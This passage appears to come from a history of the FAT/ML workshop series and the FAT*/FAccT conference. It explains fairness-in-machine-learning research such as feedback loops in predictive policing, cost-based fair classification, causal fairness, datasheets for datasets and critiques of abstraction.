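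Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the discoveries. When a patrol discovers a crime in A, the department adds the ball only with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn. For a crime discovered in B, the probability is A's share. In the last row of the table, A gets 80 of every 100 patrols. Those 80 patrols discover 48 crimes, and the department keeps 20% of them, or 9.6. The 20 patrols in B discover 10 crimes, and it keeps 80%, or 8. The ratio of 9.6 to 8 matches that of the true crime rates, 6 to 5, so A's share drifts back towards 54.5%. The department changes only what it feeds into the software, so it can use the correction with a commercial product whose workings it can't see.

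The price is lost data. In that example the department discards about 40 of its 58 discoveries.

Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents reduce the problem but do not solve it, even though these reports do not depend on patrols. Suppose that for every patrol, residents report on average 0.6 crimes in A and 0.5 in B, and each report adds a ball. A's share then settles at about 57%, which is slightly too high. If residents report only a tenth as many crimes, A's share settles at about 73%.

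The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in A, they will find more crime there even when behaviour is identical in both places. Because the model doesn't account for how officers act once they arrive, the corrected records will reproduce that bias in full.

Courts can create the same kind of gap in the records. At a conference in December 2017, Jure Leskovec of Stanford University described an imagined judge who releases young defendants only if their families come to the hearing. Maurya (2018) transcribed his account in *IEEE Big Data 2017 Panel Discussion on Bias and Transparency*. The data do not record who attended, and they show only how released defendants behaved. A program trained on them would therefore learn that young people commit no crimes, and crime would rise once a court relied on it. Leskovec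 added that even a supposedly fair algorithm, tested with the most care, would make this mistake.

### Turning fairness into a matter of costs

The covariance method from Lille works only with classifiers based on a decision boundary. Alekh Agarwal, Alina Beygelzimer, Miroslav Dudík and John Langford wanted a method that would work with almost any classifier and many definitions of fairness, and they presented a preliminary version of their work in Halifax. Hanna Wallach, one of FAT/ML's organisers, joined them for the full paper, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018).

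Their method requires a program for cost-sensitive training. Ordinary training gives every wrong answer a penalty of 1 and every right answer a penalty of 0. In cost-sensitive training, each person in the data has two penalties, one for accepting them and one for rejecting them, and the program looks for the classifier with the lowest total. Such programs already existed for several common types of classifier, and they need no information about fairness or about anyone's sex or race.

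To equalise acceptance rates, the method adds a charge for accepting anyone from the favoured group and gives a discount for accepting anyone from the other. The charge and discount must balance:

pₘδₘ + p_wδ_w = 0

Here pₘ and p_w are the shares of men and women in the data, and δₘ and δ_w are the changes in the penalty for accepting them. If men are two thirds of the data and the penalty for accepting a man rises by 0.1, the penalty for accepting a woman must fall by 0.2.

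If someone deserves acceptance with probability q, rejecting them carries an average penalty of q, and accepting them carries an average penalty of (1 − q) + δ. Accepting therefore has the lower average penalty when q is above (1 + δ)/2. With these penalties, the cut-off is 0.55 for a man and 0.40 for a woman, much like the separate thresholds that Fish and colleagues had used. But the program needs people's sex only during training, to set the penalties. If sex isn't one of the classifier's inputs, the classifier can narrow the gap only through other details that differ between men and women.

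Agarwal and colleagues treated the remaining problem, finding the right penalties, as a game between two players. One trains the classifier that minimizes error plus the current penalties. The other raises the penalties for whichever fairness requirements that classifier breaks. Over many rounds, the average of their moves approaches a point where neither can gain by changing strategy.

That average is a mixture of many classifiers, and the system picks one at random for each case, so two identical applicants can get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues also offered a version that tries a grid of penalties for violating the fairness constraints and keeps a single classifier, but the grid quickly becomes too large as groups are added. With four groups instead of two, it has three dimensions for equal acceptance rates and six for equalised odds (equal false positive and false negative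 rates).

They proved that the mixture's error comes close to the lowest that any fair mixture of the available classifiers could reach. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For most types of classifier, the margin by which a group's acceptance rate may be off shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times as wide for a group of 100 people as for one of 10,000.

They tested the method on the Adult census data, ProPublica's COMPAS data, records of American law students taking the bar exam, and a Dutch census. It generally matched or beat three older methods. Relabelling, which Žliobaitė's paper calls massaging, often lost more accuracy than necessary. Reweighting the training examples often left a substantial gap. The third method, which adjusts a finished classifier's output, removed the gap but sometimes made more mistakes. Accuracy fell only slightly on most of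 the data sets. The relative increase in errors was largest on the Dutch census.

One advantage of the new method is that it does not need a person's sex or race when making a decision. But Agarwal and colleagues gave that information to every classifier to make the comparison even, so the results don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose if the law forbade it to use sex or race at that point.

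The method also doesn't cover every definition of fairness. It can equalise the error rates that ProPublica compared, but it can't enforce predictive parity, Northpointe's test, because that test applies only to the people the classifier labels high risk, and this group changes whenever the classifier does. A user can ask for several definitions at once, but if they contradict each other, the guarantee becomes meaningless.

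### Who decides what is fair

Michael Skirpan of the University of Colorado Boulder and Micha Gorelick of Fast Forward Labs thought researchers had skipped an earlier question. In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), they objected that any engineer with a data set could write a notion of fairness into a system without anyone else's agreement. They proposed calling a system fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the particular setting and the people it affects have a way to accept or dispute the result.

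They divided the subject into three questions: whether it is fair to build a system at all, if so, whether there is a fair technical approach, and whether the system's results are fair once it exists. They argued that researchers had worked almost entirely on the last two and nearly always took fairness to mean the absence of unequal effects on known protected groups. The few exceptions included the scientists who had called for a halt to autonomous weapons.

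Skirpan and Gorelick's main example was software that infers mental health from social media posts. Researchers had published peer-reviewed work of this kind, and it appeared acceptable. Facebook then classified teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless", and many users were angry. Making the error rate equal for boys and girls would not have addressed the users' complaint. Skirpan and Gorelick asked whether someone who has never sought therapy or a diagnosis should be open to such a classification at all.

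Skirpan and Gorelick also separated goals that nearly everyone shares from goals that people dispute. Doctors and patients agree that a program reading a scan should find tumours as accurately as possible, but there is no such agreement about predicting whether a convicted person will reoffend. They made a related criticism of the fair-learning work that Morgenstern had presented in New York, in which an engineer decides what counts as quality. They were more sympathetic to models that people can understand, because someone who can follow a decision can challenge it, though they added that a clear explanation doesn't make a decision fair.

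Langford gave the technical researchers' answer at the December panel, where he cited the Halifax paper. He said his team could create a learning algorithm to satisfy any definition of fairness. Dwork, a fellow panellist, asked what happens when definitions conflict. "So you have to choose one", he replied, and he left the choice to "people". She then asked about individual fairness, the idea from her 2012 paper that similar people should receive similar treatment. He said he would need to know the exact definition first.

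Langford's general claim was too broad, since his own paper excludes predictive parity and calibration. But he and Skirpan and Gorelick agreed that an algorithm cannot choose the definition of fairness. They disagreed about how much of that choice was the engineer's job. Langford treated it as an instruction from outside, but Skirpan and Gorelick held that an engineer who accepts the instruction without asking who gave it has already taken a side.

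Dwork's example from the panel supports them. A law student had told her that judges in New York State may consider only the risk of flight when setting bail. But some defendants miss court because they can't afford the journey. A score could predict absences accurately, with equal error rates for every race, and still help to jail people for being poor. No standard definition of fairness would fix that, because the problem is what the score predicts.

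Skirpan and Gorelick proposed that engineers consult vulnerable communities and independent advocacy groups, but they did not say who should prevail if those groups disagree, or whether an objection can stop a system. Defendants and victims of crime, for example, may well want different balances between false positives and false negatives, and a channel for dissent would reveal that disagreement without resolving it.

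### The plan for a conference

The organisers of FAT* announced the new conference in the week of the Halifax meeting. In *FAT* Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency* (2017), a notice posted online on 14 August, they warned that automated systems could entrench biases, hinder due process and give the holders of data an advantage over the people who produce it. They wanted an annual meeting for a more diverse community than the existing workshops served, since most of those belonged to one technical field. The asterisk, pronounced "star", replaced the "ML" in FAT/ML. The researcher Sebastian Benthall explained in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* that it is a computing symbol that can stand for anything.

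The researcher danah boyd told a mailing list for internet researchers that the conference was emerging "after multiple years as a workshop". In the same message, she invited papers on law, policy and social science, one of the conference's six tracks. She and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington chaired the track.

Bringing these fields together created a publication problem. Computer scientists often treat a conference paper as the final publication, while many other scholars need to publish in journals, which may refuse work that has already appeared. FAT/ML had avoided the problem by making every paper non-archival. In the call for papers for FAT*, the organisers let authors choose between an archival paper, which would appear in full in the proceedings, and a non-archival one, which would appear only as an abstract. Both had to meet the same standard, and reviewers would not know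 which was which. PMLR's contents list for the published proceedings includes a one-page paper on automated analysis of social media.

The call also welcomed unchanged or longer versions of papers that had already appeared at non-archival workshops. Ensign and colleagues submitted their feedback-loop paper this way, and it fills twelve pages of the FAT* proceedings. Agarwal and colleagues published their workshop paper at ICML 2018 instead.

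### The first FAT* meeting

FAT* met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. In a press release on the ACM FAccT website, the organisers said they expected more than 450 people and had chosen 17 papers and six tutorials. The conference sold out. The call for papers for the 2019 conference gives the 2018 acceptance rate as 25%, which implies about 70 submissions. Google, Facebook, the software firm H2O.ai, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative helped pay for the conference.

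FAT/ML's organisers held many of the senior positions. Barocas, by then at Cornell University, was general chair. Friedler led the programme committee with Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, and Scheidegger was one of the track chairs. Kroll and Venkatasubramanian handled the press. Arvind Narayanan, who had helped organise DAT, co-chaired the track on measurement and audits, according to the committee list kept by ACM FAccT.

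Besides FAT/ML and DAT, the founders said they were building on Ethics in NLP, a workshop on software that handles language, and FATREC, a workshop on recommender systems. They also borrowed wording for their call from several events, including the *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web*, planned for Perth in April 2017.

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor of government who directed the university's Data Privacy Lab, argued in her keynote that unelected technology designers now make policy. In the other keynote, Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, spoke about what makes discrimination wrong, and Dwork led the discussion afterwards. In one tutorial, the statistician Kristian Lum, the entrepreneur Terrence Wilkerson and a public defender taught computer scientists about jail before trial. Narayanan's tutorial for social scientists was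 titled "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics".

The programme committee gave one best-paper award to Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson for a mathematical study of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The other went to Chouldechova and three colleagues for a study of a risk score that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Friedler praised the second study for combining statistics with social context, and said it was the kind of work she hoped FAT* would encourage.

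Benthall admired that paper too, but thought the conference as a whole relied too much on turning ethics into mathematics. He argued that because definitions of fairness conflict, the choice between them is political and has no scientific answer. He also noticed that few papers criticised large technology companies directly, while several examined software used by local governments.

His sharpest example was "Gender Shades", in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis products performed worse on women and darker-skinned people, and especially on darker-skinned women. The speakers reported that some of the companies had since improved their products. Some of the audience saw this as a victory for accountability, while others could not celebrate because the improvements made the products better tools for surveillance. Skirpan and Gorelick's questions help explain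 the split, since the first group was judging the system's results while the second doubted that anyone should build it. Benthall suggested that the conference add a "J" to its name, for justice.

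## The 2018 workshop at ICML in Stockholm and what followed

The fifth FAT/ML workshop met in Stockholm on Sunday 15 July 2018, nearly five months after the first FAT* conference in New York. It was co-located with ICML, as the Lille workshop had been, and was the last of the series.

ICML 2018 accepted 621 of 2,473 submissions, more than twice as many papers as in 2015. It shared its workshop days with three artificial intelligence conferences, including the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The four conferences together ran 67 workshops from 13 to 15 July.

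FAT/ML and three other workshops formed a "Fairness, Interpretability, and Explainability Federation of Workshops". IJCAI's *Workshops* (2018) lists the other three as the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), the Workshop on Interpretable & Reasonable Deep Learning and its Applications (IReDLiA) and the Workshop on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI). All three were about understanding how a model reaches its results.

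The FAT/ML (2018) call for papers gave the dates as 14 and 15 July. But the federation had one room for those two days, and WHI met on the 14th, according to *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Been Kim, Kush Varshney and Adrian Weller, eds., 2018). In *機械学習の公平性と解釈可能性 / Fairness, Interpretability, and Explainability Federation of Workshops*, slides for a Japanese reading group two weeks later, Kon (2018) put FAT/ML on the 15th alone and counted two invited talks, eight contributed talks and 20 posters. If none of the contributed talks also had a poster, the organisers had accepted 28 papers, seven times as many as were presented in the afternoon in Lille.

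The call doesn't list the organisers or speakers. According to the call, the workshop would have "a special emphasis on causal inference", the study of cause and effect rather than mere correlation. A separate ICML workshop on machine learning for causal inference met in another room on the same Sunday.

### Explanations for different people

The federation brought transparency, FAT/ML's third theme, together with a field that had developed its own methods. It was timely because the European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, had taken effect in May. Kon presented the law as giving people a right to a meaningful explanation of decisions about them, though lawyers dispute how far that right goes.

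At WHI, Richard Tomsett and colleagues asked whom an explanation is for. In Kon's summary of their loan example, the bank employee who carries out a decision needs an explanation of it but doesn't need to see how the whole system works. Past applicants, whose records trained the model, need to see how the system works but don't need an explanation of the decision. A regulator needs both. A demand for "transparency" therefore needs to specify who is asking.

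David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola tested whether similar cases receive similar explanations. One method they tested, LIME, explains a complicated model's decision about one person by fitting a simple model to invented cases that resemble that person. They found that LIME could give quite different explanations for nearly identical cases. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants to contest a decision, because two applicants with almost the same finances could receive different reasons for the same refusal, and at least one of them may try to fix something that made no difference.

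Hanna Wallach, a FAT/ML organiser in Lille and New York, also had a paper at WHI. She, Ming Yin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied whether telling people a model's accuracy changes how much they trust it.

### What was new in the call

The organisers kept the 2016 rules on four-page papers, double-blind review and non-archival status. Authors had until 1 May to submit. Many of the 2016 questions recurred, including who should decide what is fair.

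The new questions were about causes and data. The organisers asked how to measure bias in training data, whether better data collection could limit it, and whether other sources of information could help correct it. They also asked whether a model could be interpretable without revealing private information used to build it. An explanation can reveal such information, for example by citing the record of a similar past applicant to justify a decision.

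The causal questions came from a worry that machine learning's usual emphasis on prediction makes its results hard to act on. In Dwork's bail example from the December 2017 panel, a score can predict that a defendant will probably miss a hearing, but not whether paying the defendant's bus fare would prevent that. To find out, the court needs to compare defendants whose fares it paid with defendants whose fares it didn't, and past records may contain no cases in which it paid. The organisers asked for systems that recommend changes to the causes of an outcome, and for ways to evaluate those changes.

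In the main ICML programme, Lydia Liu and four colleagues, including FAT/ML co-founder Moritz Hardt, showed that a fairness rule can leave the group it is meant to help worse off. Their paper, "Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning", won a best-paper award.

Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. Someone who will repay with probability 0.8 gains 30 points on average (0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 150). At 0.7 the average gain is 7.5 points, and at 0.6 the average loss is 15. Now suppose a bank would normally lend only to people at 0.8 or above, and a rule makes it accept more people from a disadvantaged group. If the bank lowers its cutoff to 0.7, the extra borrowers benefit on average. If it has to go down to 0.6 to equalize acceptance rates, the last borrowers it accepts lose points on average, and the group's credit may get worse, which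 the acceptance rates alone would not show.

### Why causes differ from rates

Demographic parity and many of the other fairness measures discussed at the earlier workshops compare rates between groups, which anyone with the records can do. These rates may not show whether a lender or an employer discriminates, because that is a causal question.

For example, an employer might receive applications for warehouse and office jobs from 100 men and 100 women, and accept these numbers:

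| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Office jobs | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Both | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

The women's overall rate is 0.54 times the men's, so the employer fails the 80% rule badly. But within each kind of job, men and women have the same chance, 60% for the warehouse and 20% for the office.

The same table could result whether or not any woman missed out on a job because she was a woman. The answer depends on why the women applied where they did. If they preferred office work, and the applicants for each kind of job were equally qualified, the employer would have treated them the same had they been men. If a recruiter steered them away from the warehouse because they were women, the employer caused the gap.

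Equal acceptance rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women are qualified, and the employer accepts all 50 qualified men but only 50 of the qualified women. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, which satisfies demographic parity, but the employer has rejected 20 women it would have accepted if they were men.

Matt Kusner and three colleagues had turned this kind of question into a definition in "Counterfactual Fairness" (2017). A prediction Ŷ is fair to a person with features x and protected attribute a if, for every possible result y and every other value a′ of the attribute,

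P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if the attribute had been a′ and everything else that would then have been different had changed too. For a woman in the example, that includes the kind of job she would have applied for. Changing "woman" to "man" on her form and running the program again doesn't give this prediction, because the rest of the form stays the same.

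The weakness is that nobody observes the second world, so a researcher has to calculate it from an assumed causal graph, a diagram of which things affect which others. The data often fit several graphs equally well. Some philosophers and statisticians also doubt that it makes sense to imagine one person with a different race or sex and everything else adjusted to match. Causal definitions address a better question than comparisons of rates do, but an employer could challenge an unfavorable result by disputing the graph.

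Researchers who study hiring partly avoid this problem by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. Because they choose the names, they can measure how employers respond to an applicant's apparent sex without assuming a graph. The method can't detect unfairness that occurred before the application, such as the recruiter's steering.

### Data that leave people out

Several Stockholm papers concerned information missing from the training data. As a remedy, Timnit Gebru, Jamie Morgenstern, Wallach and four colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that people who release data publish a datasheet with it. Electronics manufacturers already do this for each component, describing its characteristics and recommended use.

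A datasheet records when, where and how a dataset's makers gathered the data, and what uses they recommend. If the data are about people, it also covers their demographics and whether they consented. The team wrote prototypes for a set of film reviews and for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs that researchers used to test face recognition.

The photographs are an example of why demographics belong in the document. Other researchers had estimated that 77.5% of the faces in the collection were male. A program that was wrong about 1% of men and 10% of women would be about 97% accurate on such a collection, and a buyer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect the higher error rate for women.

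Writing the prototypes exposed gaps and repetition in the questions, so the team revised them. Product teams at two large American technology companies then tried the revised questions, lawyers reviewed them, and dozens of researchers, practitioners and policymakers commented on a draft posted in March 2018. This was a good way to find out whether people could answer the questions, but it didn't test whether a datasheet stops anyone from misusing the data, and a company can fill one in honestly and still sell the product.

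Even so, datasheets probably had more practical influence than anything else shown in Stockholm. *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version of the paper in 2021. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the word "datasheets". It requires makers of high-risk systems to include, where relevant, datasheets on their training data in the technical documentation, describing where the data came from and how the makers selected and labelled them.

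Maria De-Arteaga, Artur Dubrawski and Alexandra Chouldechova dealt with the problem of "selective labels", in which outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions, as in Leskovec's story of the imagined judge.

The usual correction is to give extra weight to the observed cases. If judges release 10 of 100 similar defendants and 2 of the 10 reoffend, each of the 10 can stand for ten people, and the estimate is that 20 of the 100 would reoffend if released. If the judges release none of the 100, there are no observed cases to weight, so the method fails even if the records contain every fact the judges considered.

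De-Arteaga and her colleagues proposed that where experts nearly always make the same decision, researchers fill in the missing outcomes as if the experts were right, then train the model on the enlarged data. In the example, the model would learn that all 100 defendants were dangerous. This is sensible if the judges agree because the danger is obvious, but harmful if they agree because they share a prejudice, and the records of those 100 people don't show which is the case. The team therefore also suggested using the method to check whether a model trained on such records is likely to be unreliable or discriminatory. They and Vincent Jeanselme posted a fuller version in 2021, with tests on child-welfare data.

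Pratik Gajane and Mykola Pechenizkiy, who had sat on the closing panel in Lille, matched computer scientists' definitions of fairness with theories of justice from the social sciences. Kon picked out their survey from the day's papers. They criticised the existing definitions and suggested two ideas that researchers had not yet formalised. One, from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that people should bear the results of their choices but not of bad luck in their circumstances. The other, from the economist Amartya Sen, is that equality should be measured by what people are able to do. A wheelchair user and a person who can walk may receive the same travel grant but not be equally able to get to work.

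Both ideas would be hard to build into a classifier. A credit record shows that someone missed a payment, but it rarely shows whether that was a choice or bad luck.

Kon concluded that the field was still trying to agree on its definitions and would advance quickly as laws appeared. About fifty experts had reached a similar view of the science at a meeting in Philadelphia that March. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova, 2018), a report on the meeting, described how the field had grown from a niche into a major subfield within two years, while understanding of its basic questions remained "in its infancy".

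### The end of the series

FAT/ML's organisers don't seem to have meant Stockholm to be the last workshop. They proposed another for that December at NIPS, where the series had begun. The evidence is the abstract of NIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*, whose organisers called their event a complement to "the FATML proposal". They offered to link the two workshops and said both teams thought there was enough material for more than two days.

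FAT/ML does not appear to have met at NIPS in 2018 or anywhere else afterwards. The ethics workshop at NIPS went ahead and covered some of the same topics. Wallach gave an invited talk on what people in industry need to make their systems fairer, and there were contributed talks on individual fairness and on explanations. NIPS (2018) also scheduled workshops on causal learning and on correcting trends in machine learning.

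FAT/ML most likely ended because of FAT*, which had taken on many of its organisers and offered authors archival publication, which the workshop did not. FAT* can't be the whole explanation, since the organisers were still proposing workshops after it had started. Workshops on these subjects also remained useful. WHI, FAT/ML's partner in Stockholm, reached its fifth edition in July 2020, again at ICML.

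FAT* became part of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in time for its second meeting, in Atlanta in January 2019. The third was in Barcelona a year later. ACM FAT*'s *2020 program* (2020) lists the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt and the computer scientist Carlos Castillo as chairs. The conference changed its name to ACM FAccT later in 2020 and met online in 2021. In 2026 it met in Montreal, where Barocas and Hardt had held the first FAT/ML workshop.

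### Criticism from the workshop's own organisers

The first session in Atlanta, chaired by Wallach, was about how researchers frame their problems. The programme kept by ACM FAccT lists three papers, all of which challenged habits that FAT/ML had helped to form. Samir Passi and Barocas had spent months watching a company's data scientists, and argued that a team makes ethical choices when it decides what to predict, well before anyone tests for bias. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell found that researchers in educational and employment testing had worked out many of the same definitions of fairness half a century earlier.

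The third paper was "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had helped organise FAT/ML. Abstraction is the computer scientist's habit of ignoring everything about a problem except its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. The five argued that this habit can make a fairness method ineffective or even dangerous, because it leaves out much of what makes a decision fair. They described five "traps".

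In the framing trap, researchers model the algorithm but leave out the people who use it. A court can be unfair even when its risk score has equal error rates for black and white defendants. Suppose the score wrongly flags 30 of every 100 harmless defendants of each race. If judges jail 90% of the black defendants it flags and 60% of the white ones, they jail 27 of every 100 harmless black defendants and 18 of every 100 harmless white ones.

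The portability trap is to move a method from one setting to another as if fairness meant the same in both. Programmers value code they can reuse, but a definition that suits hiring may be wrong for bail. The formalism trap is to expect mathematics to capture all of fairness, including whether a person had a chance to object. The ripple-effect trap is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it, as when judges start to care more about whatever the score measures. The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology.

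Skirpan and Gorelick had made the last point in Halifax, and Benthall had complained about the mathematics of ethics after the first FAT*. The 2019 paper was harder for technical researchers to dismiss because two of its authors had produced the kind of work it criticised. They co-wrote the feedback-loop paper from Halifax, whose method falls into what the 2019 paper calls a framing trap, because it corrects where police go but takes no account of how officers treat people when they get there.

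The five recommended that designers focus on the process of building a system and include people and institutions in what they study. This is good advice, but it is hard to know where to stop. A model of a court could include its judges, then the lawyers, the police and the legislature, and each addition makes the model harder to test. Narrow results can still be useful. Chouldechova's equation leaves out nearly everything about courts, but it explained why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the same score.
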